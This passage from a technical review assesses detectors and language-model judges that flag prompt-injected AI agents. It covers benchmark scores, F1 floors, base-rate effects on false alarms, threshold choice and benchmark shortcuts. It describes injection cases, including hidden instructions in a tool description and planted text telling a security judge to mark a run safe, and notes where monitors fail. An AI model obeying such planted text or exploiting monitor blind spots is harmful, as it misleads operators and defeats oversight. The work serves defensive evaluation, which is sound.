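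A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores. An answer earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if the category is also right. The method gives more weight to whichever class the judge gets wrong more often. In simplified form, that class's weight is 1 + λ × gap, where the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two classes. With λ = 1, the accuracies above would give safe cases a weight of 1.22 and leave unsafe cases at 1. After this stage, accuracy was 78.4% on safe cases and 86.4% on unsafe ones.

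Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard as a guard on running agents. Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it reduced attack success by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests misuse, it reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell more sharply, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

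### Newer results on ATBench

StepGuard scored 71.2% on ATBench in August 2026, below the 76.7% that Li and colleagues had published for GPT-5.4 in April. But when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, its F1 was only 69.8%. Different prompts or settings may explain the difference. The ranking of StepGuard and GPT-5.4 is uncertain, because the two GPT-5.4 scores differ by about seven points and StepGuard leads the lower one by only 1.4.

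*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) claims performance comparable to GPT-5.4 with models as small as 0.8 billion parameters. Its developers trained them on only about 1,000 examples, chosen by estimating how much each would influence the model. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends ATBench with 500 runs each for OpenClaw, an agent that works across applications, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

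ATBench and StepGuard report no results for closed models newer than GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, so the 76.7% reflects only what one generation of models achieved with one prompt. AgentDoG, ATBench and StepGuard also share researchers and a risk classification scheme, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

### Reasons in words, and how far to trust them

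Language-model judges can handle risks and tools that weren't in their training data. When Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard only on examples of malicious users and indirect injections, its F1 on ATBench's other six risk sources was 78.1%, compared with 80.7% after training on all eight.

A judge can also explain its verdict in ordinary language, which is more useful to an operator than a risk score, but the explanation may be wrong. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs in ATBench but named the right source for only 34%. It correctly named malicious users as the source 74% of the time, but malicious tools almost never. In one published case, an attacker had hidden instructions in a tool's description. All four judges shown called the run unsafe, but most blamed something more familiar, such as misinformation or the user's input. An operator who trusted an explanation that blamed the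 user's input could investigate an innocent employee.

### Cost and delay

Reading a trajectory with a large model is slower than running a small classifier, as Advani's timings showed. Checking after every step also requires rereading the earlier ones. If a run has 20 steps of 400 tokens each, judging it once at the end uses 8,000 tokens of input. Judging it after every step uses 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 84,000, unless the software can reuse its processing of earlier steps.

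Waiting until the end of a run to judge it saves money but gives up the chance to stop a harmful action. AgentDoG 1.5 can check an OpenClaw run just before the agent delivers its final response, which is usually too late to prevent the harm.

### Verdicts that change

A judge may give different verdicts on the same trajectory when asked more than once. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentDoG's verdict flipped for 6.3% of safe examples and 0.4% of unsafe ones. For TS-Guard, which tends to miss attacks, the verdict flipped for 0.7% of safe examples and 8.6% of unsafe ones. In general, judges were least stable on the class they got wrong most often. Taking the majority answer over several runs could reduce this variation, but it would multiply the number of model calls and wouldn't correct a consistent bias, such as the AgentDrift judge's bias against hard negatives.

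Verdicts also depend on the definition of success. INFUSE used both a language-model judge and fixed checks to count successful injections. The average success rate was 19.6% by the judge's count and 15.4% by the fixed checks. The judge's rules count an injection as successful if the planted instruction influences a decision by the agent, but not if the agent only notices or quotes it. The fixed checks look for evidence such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server.

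### An attacker can write to the judge too

A judge that reads the agent's observations also reads any text an attacker has placed in them. The supplier's message could contain a false note that the user has approved the transfer, or an instruction for any security model to mark the run as safe. The judge has the same weakness as the agent, because its instructions and the untrusted trajectory arrive in one input. If both use the same model, an attack that fools one may be more likely to fool the other.

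The results above don't establish how well judges resist such attacks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests didn't cover attackers who adapt to the guard. An operator could show the judge only the user's request and the agent's calls, without the observations. This would remove the most direct route for the attack, although planted text could still reach the judge if the agent copied it into a call's arguments. The judge would also lose evidence it may need, such as the bill that explains why an agent is paying a new company.

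### A deployed example from Google

Google sells a service that combines cheap detectors with a slower analysis of suspicious runs. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it works in three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
2. A second analysis reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in words.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and their arguments.

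The service looks for five kinds of problem: misuse of tools, abuse of permissions, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of resources. It classes indirect prompt injection as misuse of tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the service works alongside another detector, which looks for signs such as connections to known malicious addresses.

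The layers save money because most sessions never reach the expensive analysis, but that analysis can only catch attacks that the first layer forwards. If the first layer forwards 80% of attacks and the second recognises 90% of those, the service catches 72% overall. An injection that changes only the recipient of an ordinary reply might look too normal for the first layer to forward.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, using OpenTelemetry logs, so it doesn't slow the agent but also can't block its actions. Customers have to request access, run their agents on Google's platform and log the full text of prompts and responses.

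Google Cloud's documentation gives no recall, precision or false-alarm rate for the service. To get those figures, a customer would have to run labelled attacks and ordinary tasks through their own agent and count the alerts.

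## What an F1 score measures and how many false alarms it implies

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score. Eight of the eleven evaluations reviewed in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* report one. F1 depends partly on the share of attacks in the test set. In the reviewed test sets that mix harmless and harmful cases, between 16.5% and 86.3% of cases are attacks or anomalies. Most operators would expect a far smaller share in their own logs.

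### The score for flagging everything

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. Now let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. As shares of all cases, TP is pr, FP is (1 − p)f and FN is p(1 − r). Substituting these gives

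F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. A detector that flags everything has r = 1 and f = 1, so its F1 is

2p / (1 + p)

The F1 score from flagging every case is a natural minimum baseline. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier that gives every case the same score maximizes its expected F1 by flagging them all, whatever the base rate.

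A detector that flags everything would get a high F1 score on the test sets common in this field. It would score 0.62 on DriftNet's test set, where 775 of 1,722 runs are attacks, and 0.66 on ATBench. On all of RAS-Eval, where attacks make up 86% of sessions, it would score 0.93.

Some published scores are close to these floors. The random forest that Zavrak trained on ATBench has an F1 of 0.669, almost the same as the score for flagging every session. Yet it caught 61% of attacks while flagging only 21% of benign sessions, and its AUROC was 0.784. F1 does not directly count the 79% of benign sessions it did not flag.

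A useful detector can score below the floor. Zavrak's logistic regression on RAS-Eval caught 87% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and its F1 was 0.920. So a score near the floor on such a dataset doesn't prove a detector is useless, and a high F1 isn't much evidence that it is good.

### One name for several formulas

The F1 above is for the attack class. Researchers can also calculate an F1 for the benign class and combine the two into one score, usually called macro F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the classes' F1 scores, while the other averages precision and recall across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, and the formulas can rank classifiers differently.

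Zavrak's GraphSAGE results show how much the choice matters. On RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE had a recall of 0.769 and a false-alarm rate of 0.107. Applying these rates to the whole dataset gives four possible scores for the same predictions.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 for attacks | 0.86 |
| F1 for benign sessions | 0.53 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean of average precision and average recall | 0.75 |

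The published score of 0.731 fits either kind of macro F1 better than an F1 for attacks alone. The current version of the paper lists macro F1 among its metrics but labels the scores in its results tables only as "F1". The table of classical classifiers appears to use the attack-only formula, based on the same arithmetic.

| Classifier on RAS-Eval | Recall | False-alarm rate | Attack-only F1, recalculated | Average over both classes, recalculated | Published F1 |
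|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.769 | 0.107 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.731 |
| GAT | 0.832 | 0.178 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.128 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.920 |
| XGBoost | 0.927 | 0.071 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.958 |

These recalculated values won't match the published scores exactly, because they use rounded averages over three runs and the class counts of the whole dataset. But a different mix of classes in the test sets can't explain the pattern. With GraphSAGE's recall and false-alarm rate, attacks would have to make up about 24% of the test sessions to produce an attack-only F1 of 0.731, and they make up 86% of RAS-Eval.

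Logistic regression's F1 score is about 0.06 higher than GraphSAGE's when both are calculated with the attack-only formula, compared with 0.19 higher in the two published tables. Both models have an AUROC of 0.917.

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for attacks and benign sessions, so it needs a different floor. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of zero for benign sessions, which makes its macro F1 half the attack-only floor, or 0.46 on RAS-Eval and 0.33 on ATBench. On a balanced test set, a coin toss scores about 0.50, which is better than flagging everything, so it is the fairer comparison for TrajAD's macro F1 of 81.8%. Macro F1 still depends on the base rate because it includes each class's precision, which changes with that class's share of cases, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains.

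### Published scores by unit and floor

F1 scores also differ in what the detector classifies, which may be a prompt, a step, a whole session or one agent in a group.

Some of the highest scores come from detectors that don't examine agent behaviour. *A Novel GNN-based Approach for Detection of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jadhav, Singh and colleagues) reports an F1 of 0.9799 for a graph neural network developed at the University of Essex with the telecoms company BT. Its graph represents the text of a single prompt. Each node is a word or part of a word, described by an embedding and two sentiment scores, and edges join nearby words. The classifier receives no information about tool calls, so it can't determine whether an agent obeyed the prompt.

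Jadhav and colleagues trained their network on 80% of 5,000 prompts from a public collection and used the other 1,000 for validation. They don't publish the confusion matrix, but their accuracy, precision and recall fit a network that caught 317 of 323 attacks and raised seven false alarms in 1,000 prompts. The scores of the three simpler classifiers in the same table fit 310 attacks in 1,000 prompts, so the comparison seems to use different splits of the data. Jadhav and colleagues also used validation accuracy to choose which version of the network to keep, and they describe no separate test set, so the published score is probably somewhat optimistic.

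The next table lists this score alongside others from the same field. The floors are calculated from the class counts, and BlindGuard's F1 is the value derived earlier from its AUROC.

| Detector and test data | Unit | Share of attacks or anomalies | F1 for flagging everything | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex graph classifier | Prompt | 32% | 0.49 | 0.980 |
| DriftNet, hijacked steps | Step | 18% | 0.30 | 0.983 |
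| DriftNet, whole runs | Session | 45% | 0.62 | 0.983 |
| Surface baseline on DriftNet's test set | Session | 45% | 0.62 | 0.678 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | Session | 50% | 0.67 | 0.965 |
| Trajectory Guard, Galileo | Session | 50% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4, ATBench | Session | 50% | 0.66 | 0.767 |
| Random forest, ATBench | Session | 50% | 0.66 | 0.669 |
| Random forest, RAS-Eval | Session | 86% | 0.93 | 0.972 |
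| Logistic regression, RAS-Eval | Session | 86% | 0.93 | 0.920 |
| BlindGuard, prompt attacks on CSQA in a chain | Agent | 38% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The random forest's 0.972 on RAS-Eval is about 62% of the way from its floor to a perfect score, while DriftNet's similar score of 0.983 is about 96% of the way. DriftNet's score for hijacked steps has an even lower floor, but consecutive steps in a run often share a label and are not independent tests.

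Scores for different units, such as prompts and sessions, can't be compared directly, even after allowing for the floor. The Essex classifier's false-alarm rate is about 1% per prompt, so checking ten pieces of text per session would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless sessions if its errors were independent.

### From the test set to 100,000 sessions

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. Precision answers this, and it follows from the same three quantities:

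precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the 947 other runs, so its recall r is 0.985 and its false alarm rate f is 0.0148. Suppose these rates stayed the same on 100,000 real sessions and only the share of attacks changed.

| Share of attacks | Attacks | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, as in the test set | 45,000 | 44,303 | 813 | 98% | 0.98 |
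| 10% | 10,000 | 9,845 | 1,331 | 88% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 985 | 1,464 | 40% | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 98 | 1,477 | 6% | 0.12 |

The detector catches the same share of attacks and wrongly flags the same share of harmless sessions in every row. As attacks become rarer, false alarms rise from 813 to 1,477 because more of the sessions are harmless, while attacks caught fall from 44,303 to 98. At one attack in 1,000 sessions, the operator would investigate about 15 false alarms for every attack caught.

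This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to computer security and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by r / f, which is about 67 for DriftNet. Odds of 1 to 999 before the alarm become about 1 to 15 after it. For half of all alarms to be real, r / f would have to be 999. At DriftNet's recall, that would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one fifteenth of its rate on the test set.

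Detectors that classify prompts have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated the precision of two fine-tuned text classifiers at different ratios of harmless prompts to injections. As the ratio rose from 90:10 to 999:1, one classifier's precision fell from 0.893 to 0.070 and the other's fell from 0.813 to 0.038.

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't reflect this effect. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* would raise about 12 false alarms for every true alarm if 2% of sessions were attacks. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), another common summary, does depend on the base rate. Random scores get an AUPRC about equal to the share of attacks, so a high AUPRC can partly reflect a test set with many attacks. Zavrak's GraphSAGE has an AUPRC of 0.974 on RAS-Eval, where random scores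 would get about 0.86.

Nobody knows the true base rate for most agents, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The rate also depends on whether the operator counts every injection the agent read or only those it obeyed. A precision of 6% may still be useful. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, reviewing all 1,575 would take about 260 hours and uncover 98 attacks. Reading all 100,000 sessions would be impractical. But if the alarms blocked sessions automatically, they would interrupt 1,477 harmless ones.

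### How many harmless sessions a test needs

All of these projections depend on a false-alarm rate measured on a limited number of runs. DriftNet's 14 false alarms in 947 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 0.8% to 2.5%. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, its precision could therefore be between 4% and 11%.

A result of zero false alarms also leaves uncertainty. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

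f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection, so the true rate for such runs could be as high as 1.4%. An agent that reads many injections and resists nearly all of them could still generate a lot of false alarms at that rate.

An operator who wants half the alarms to be real when one session in 1,000 is an attack needs evidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, or more if any occur. The DriftNet test had only 947 harmless runs. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could have been 0.32%, which would mean a precision of about 24%.

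These calculations assume independent sessions, but researchers often generate many test runs from the same task. DriftNet's test runs, for example, come from only 35 tasks. If one task tends to cause false alarms, many of its runs are likely to trigger them, so the real uncertainty is greater than calculated here.

The number of false alarms also depends on the kind of harmless run. DriftNet wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs and 2.9% of hard negatives. Among 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms if all the harmless ones were ordinary and 2,900 if they were all hard negatives. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, precision at a 2% attack rate fell from 0.117 to 0.039 when hard negatives replaced all the ordinary harmless runs.

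### Choosing a threshold

Researchers often use a default threshold of 0.5 or choose the one that gives the best F1 on validation data. Neither choice depends on how much an error harms the operator.

Suppose a detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the sessions with a score of 0.3 are attacks. Lipton and colleagues showed that the threshold that maximises F1 is then half the best F1 the detector can reach. If the best F1 is 0.70, the threshold is 0.35, so the detector flags a session with a 36% chance of being an attack even though it is probably harmless. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

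If a detector is tuned for F1, whether it flags a session also depends on the other sessions tested with it. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the classifier would flag a case with a 10% chance of being positive if that was the highest chance in its batch. It wouldn't flag the same case in a large batch where every other case had a 50% chance, because the threshold there is about one third.

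An operator can avoid this by setting the threshold from costs. If a false alarm costs $20 of someone's time and a missed attack costs $1,980, the operator should investigate any session whose probability of attack is above

20 / (20 + 1,980) = 1%

If the scores are calibrated, this threshold doesn't depend on the other sessions. The costs are hard to estimate, but even a rough estimate makes the trade-off explicit.

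Another approach is to set a maximum false-alarm rate, often 1%, and report the recall at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends this because harmless prompts often make up most real traffic and even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. In *PromptShield* (2025), for example, the prompt classifier PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs, a false-alarm rate the paper describes as too high for practical use.

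The choice of measure can change which detector looks better. In *PIDS-Bench*, a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, was generally worse at ranking attacks than one based on the larger DeBERTa. But the DistilBERT classifier did better when only false-alarm rates below 10% counted, with a partial AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.850. Its precision was still lower in the comparison above, which used each classifier's F1-tuned threshold.

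*From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was between 0.9% and 12.5% for every method it tested on a mixture of prompt-injection datasets. Some methods still had a high AUPRC, partly because 88.2% of the cases were attacks. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, even the method with the highest recall would catch only about 12 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 cases, and it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

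A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on test data may have a different rate in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chose each threshold on the same harmless tool outputs used for evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. One of its harmless sets contains 339 outputs, so the three or four highest-scoring ones determine where a 1% threshold lies. *PVDetector* (2026) set its threshold on separate data, but with only 100 harmless queries. If one of those 100 triggers a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%.

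Operators can also use two thresholds, as the fraud-style detector from Yu and colleagues does, and send the sessions that score in between to a slower detector or a person. If all 1,575 of DriftNet's alarms at one attack in 1,000 went to a second detector that confirmed 90% of the attacks and 10% of the false alarms, about 89 attacks and 148 false alarms would remain, raising precision from 6% to 37%. This assumes that the second detector is as accurate on the first detector's false alarms as on other cases, but hard negatives may well trigger false alarms in both.

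### Why a score of 0.99 can mean 9%

A score of 0.99 means that a session is almost certainly an attack only if the score is calibrated for the operator's own traffic.

Training can build a different base rate into the scores. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave each attacked run a weight of 1.27 in DriftNet's whole-run loss to make up for there being fewer of them. Attacked and other runs therefore contributed to training as though they were equally common. If the base rate is the only difference between that balanced mixture and real traffic, the operator can correct a calibrated score using odds:

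new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

In the balanced mixture, where the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a session is an attack. If only one session in 1,000 is an attack, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. The correction doesn't change the order of the sessions, so an operator can still investigate the highest scores first. But it would be a mistake to block every session scoring above 0.99 on the assumption that each is almost certainly an attack.

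The correction works only if the original scores were calibrated. DriftNet gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a score above 0.99, so its scores also need checking against labelled sessions. The operator can group these sessions by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were attacks. This is difficult when attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 5,000 sessions would contain only about five attacks, too few to calibrate the high scores. The operator can label a larger share of the high-scoring sessions, as long as the calculation corrects for sampling them more often.

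### Which figures to ask for

With the four counts in the confusion matrix, an operator can calculate recall, the false-alarm rate, any version of F1 and the precision expected at another base rate. A single F1 score doesn't allow this, because many combinations of recall and false-alarm rate give the same result. An operator comparing detectors should also ask for:

- **The unit and the definition of an attack.** The counts may refer to prompts, steps, sessions or agents, and may or may not include injections that the agent resisted.
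- **False alarms by type of harmless run.** Separate counts for ordinary runs, hard negatives and resisted injections let the operator estimate the total for a different mix.
- **Recall at low false-alarm rates.** The useful rates depend on how many alarms the operator can investigate. A team that can check 100 alarms per 100,000 sessions needs the recall at about 0.1%, and a test with enough harmless sessions to measure it.
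- **How the researchers chose the threshold.** A threshold chosen on the test data makes the results look better than they would be in use.
- **The number of separate tasks.** This helps show whether 1,000 test runs are close to 1,000 independent tests or mostly repeat a few situations.

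## Whether a score holds on new tasks, tools and data

A detector can score well on its test set and still fail on an operator's own agent. Training and test runs often share tasks, invented names and tools, and sometimes a single model wrote all of them. A classifier can use any of these similarities to separate attacked runs from harmless ones without learning what an attack looks like.

### Recognising the task instead of the attack

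The simplest way to divide a dataset is to assign each session to the training or test set at random. RAS-Eval has 4,402 usable sessions but only 80 tasks, an average of 55 sessions per task, so a random split puts nearly every task in both sets.

Testing on a random split can give a misleading score, as this invented example shows. An email assistant's data include 100 sessions of summarising supplier messages, 90 of them attacked, and 100 sessions of booking meeting rooms, 10 of them attacked. Only the summarising sessions call `search_inbox`, and a classifier learns to flag any session that does. On a random split it catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless sessions, for an AUROC of 0.90. But it has only learned which task attackers targeted more often in this dataset, which won't help it detect attacks when the assistant starts drafting invoices.

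RAS-Eval may also let a classifier memorise arguments. Up to eight models carried out each task without an attack, and they may often have passed identical arguments to the tools. Those arguments would have the same hash in the metadata.

Zavrak measured the effect by comparing a random split with a task-disjoint one.

| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
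| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

The content detector's 0.891 still looks respectable. But the share of pairs that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.8% to 10.9%.

The exact size of the metadata gap is uncertain, because each test set contained only about 16 tasks and the score on unseen tasks varied a lot between the three runs. The comparison may also involve two different networks, since one of Zavrak's tables lists the 0.640 as GAT's score and another lists it as GraphSAGE's.

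Zavrak randomly split the combined dataset, which includes the RAS-Eval attacks, so the same tasks could appear in both training and testing. This is another reason to discount the high scores there.

Holding out tasks matters less when every task has a similar mix of attacked and harmless runs. In AgentDrift, 248 of the 250 tasks occur in all four categories of run, so a detector gains little from recognizing the task. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, an October 2026 study by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, tested this with several detectors. On unseen tasks, the AUROC of a logistic regression rose by 0.023 and that of a gated recurrent unit fell by 0.020, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. DriftNet's score also comes from unseen tasks, which is good practice but removes only a weak shortcut on AgentDrift.

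### Names that give away the answer

The user's name is a much better shortcut in AgentDrift. Each run has an invented "world" made up of a user, an employer, a date and three or four contacts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated these worlds in pools of 50. They launched six generation jobs per domain together, one for each kind of run, and any job that started before a shared pool existed made its own. As a result, most worlds in four of the five domains belong to only one kind of run. The email jobs started later and shared a single pool.

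Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the effect with a lookup that ignores the agent's behaviour. For each test run, it finds the same world in the training data and predicts the most common category there. If the world is new, it predicts that the run is benign. The lookup correctly classified 86.1% of runs as attacked or not attacked, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not attacked". On the task-disjoint split used for DriftNet, its accuracy was 86.9%.

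| Domain | Distinct worlds | Lookup accuracy | DriftNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 47 | 47.7% | 0.990 |
| Banking | 287 | 96.9% | 0.973 |
| Web | 271 | 93.3% | 0.981 |
| Coding | 271 | 96.2% | 0.971 |
| Medical | 293 | 98.2% | 1.000 |

The lookup figures come from AgentDrift's ordinary split and the DriftNet scores come from its task-disjoint split, but both splits use the same worlds. DriftNet's four added numbers don't identify a world, but its text embeddings cover names and companies, so it could have learned the same shortcut as the lookup.

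Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this can't explain DriftNet's step-level results, because a name doesn't determine which step contains the injection. A name alone doesn't, but names in AgentDrift often reveal the attack pattern, which nearly determines the step. The step-level scores therefore rule out a model that learned only which worlds are attacked, but not one that combined this with the injection's typical position.

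The email results are better evidence. Email worlds occur in every category, so the lookup fails on them, but DriftNet still has an F1 of 0.990. Names can't explain that score, though other regularities in the generated text might.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain propose two tests that would remove the shortcut:

- **Anonymised runs.** Replace every name, company and address with a placeholder that keeps its role, such as "contact" or "address outside the company".
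- **Held-out worlds.** Divide the data so that no world in the test set appears in training.

Neither test has yet been run on DriftNet, but Abbasi and colleagues ran versions of both on their own detectors. In the ordinary split, 99.3% of test runs share a world with the training data, but holding worlds out of training caused no detectable fall in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons. Masking the names changed a word-count classifier's score by at most 0.001.

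This doesn't mean that the detectors had learned to recognise hijacking, because AgentDrift contains enough other giveaways for a classifier to do without the names. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.999, and the word it weighted most heavily towards "harmless" was "2026", which occurs in 74% of benign training runs and 85% of resisted injections, but in only 5% of attacked runs. Other phrases recur because each prompt to the Llama model contained one worked example, which the model tended to copy. An invented domain, `ext-audit.com`, appears in 29% of injections, and 75% of hard negatives mention $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend masking such domains and amounts as well, but describe this as a workaround.

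Abbasi and colleagues also rebuilt DriftNet's design without the agent's thoughts. The rebuilt detector had an F1 of 0.973 on unseen tasks, so the agent's explanations of why it resisted an injection are probably not essential to DriftNet's high score. They didn't have DriftNet's own code or weights, so the evidence is indirect.

### When attacked and harmless runs come from different places

A classifier can also learn to recognize a run's source, such as the single attacked model in RAS-Eval or the separate datasets that Skynet's harmless and anomalous runs came from.

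The recorded runs of AgentDojo have a milder version of this problem. Abbasi and colleagues used runs from five models, and one version of GPT-4o accounts for 81.3% of the compromised ones. They removed every run with fewer than two tool calls, which excluded many more harmless runs from some models than from others. Among the remaining runs, length alone separated compromised from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.675. Giving more weight to models that are scarce among the compromised runs can partly correct for such differences, and Abbasi and colleagues did so for some of their results.

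Even when everything else matches, an injection changes more than the meaning of what the agent reads, for example by making a message longer or adding a banner to a web page. A detector that only picks up message length or banners would then appear to detect injections.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using a linear classifier, known as a probe, trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes text and images as input. They replayed 80 web-browsing tasks through the model and, at one step of each task, added an injection as a visible banner, hidden page text or text returned by a tool. On the 20 test tasks, the probe separated banner steps from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998.

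A baseline tested on the text injections used only four numbers: the step's position, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so the baseline scored an AUROC of 1.000. The probe scored 0.705 on page text and 0.771 on tool output. A real monitor wouldn't have the clean version to compare with, but the baseline's score shows that this test could be solved without reading the injected text.

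Li and colleagues made three harmless replacements for the malicious banners, each with the same position and size: gibberish text, an ordinary instruction and a coloured rectangle. The probe separated gibberish banners from clean screens about as well as it separated malicious banners from clean screens. When they compared malicious banners directly with gibberish, the 95% interval for AUROC included 0.5, the score for guessing. The probe may therefore have detected mainly that a banner was present, but 20 pairs are too few to show that the wording made no difference. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent would obey the injection, because the replay supplied the correct earlier actions at every step.

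Researchers could run the same kind of control on action logs. In the email example, they could replace the planted paragraph with a harmless one of the same length, perhaps one that asks automated assistants to give prices in euros. If the detector flags both versions equally often, it is reacting to the extra paragraph.

### Testing one set of detectors in several ways

Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven works on agent detectors, all covered in earlier sections: TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, AgentDrift's surface baseline, DriftNet, Trajectory Guard, MCPShield, Skynet, TrajAD, SentinelAgent and LlamaFirewall. Only four report a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, and none varies the share of attacks. Eight test some change in conditions, such as unseen tasks. Six of the eleven never test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five do so only in part. For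 example, Advani used outside datasets that contained no harmless runs. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

They then tested a set of detectors under several conditions. Apart from AlignmentCheck, these were their own models, so the results don't directly measure the published systems. They trained five:

- **Behaviour:** a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of steps and the average length of tool outputs.
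- **Behaviour and tools:** the same, with a count of calls to each tool.
- **Tool sequence:** a gated recurrent unit that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- **Step embeddings:** the rebuilt version of DriftNet's design.
- **Word counts:** a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each run, with less weight for common ones.

AlignmentCheck needed no training. Abbasi and colleagues ran its published prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck's input includes the user's request and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return. The table gives AUROC.

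| Detector | AgentDrift, ordinary split | AgentDrift, new domain and tools | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

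AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.856 on AgentDrift with Llama and 0.817 with Claude. On AgentDojo it had 0.930 and 0.934.

#### Rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data, then calculated precision for a log in which 2% of sessions are attacks. Precision was 5% for the detector using behaviour, 8% for behaviour and tools, and 24% for the tool sequence. Even on the ordinary split, the tool-sequence detector caught only 68% of attacks in the test data, below the 80% target. AlignmentCheck's own decision rule, which flags a run if any step looks suspicious, gave a precision of 7% with Llama and 5% with Claude.

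The two detectors that read the full text did far better. The word-count detector flagged none of the 825 harmless runs, and the step-embedding detector flagged about 0.1% of them. But these two could also benefit most from AgentDrift's repeated phrases, and both lost their advantage on AgentDojo.

#### Unseen tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool from the detector's training data. If an operator's agent makes 1,000 calls and 600 of them use such tools, coverage is 60%.

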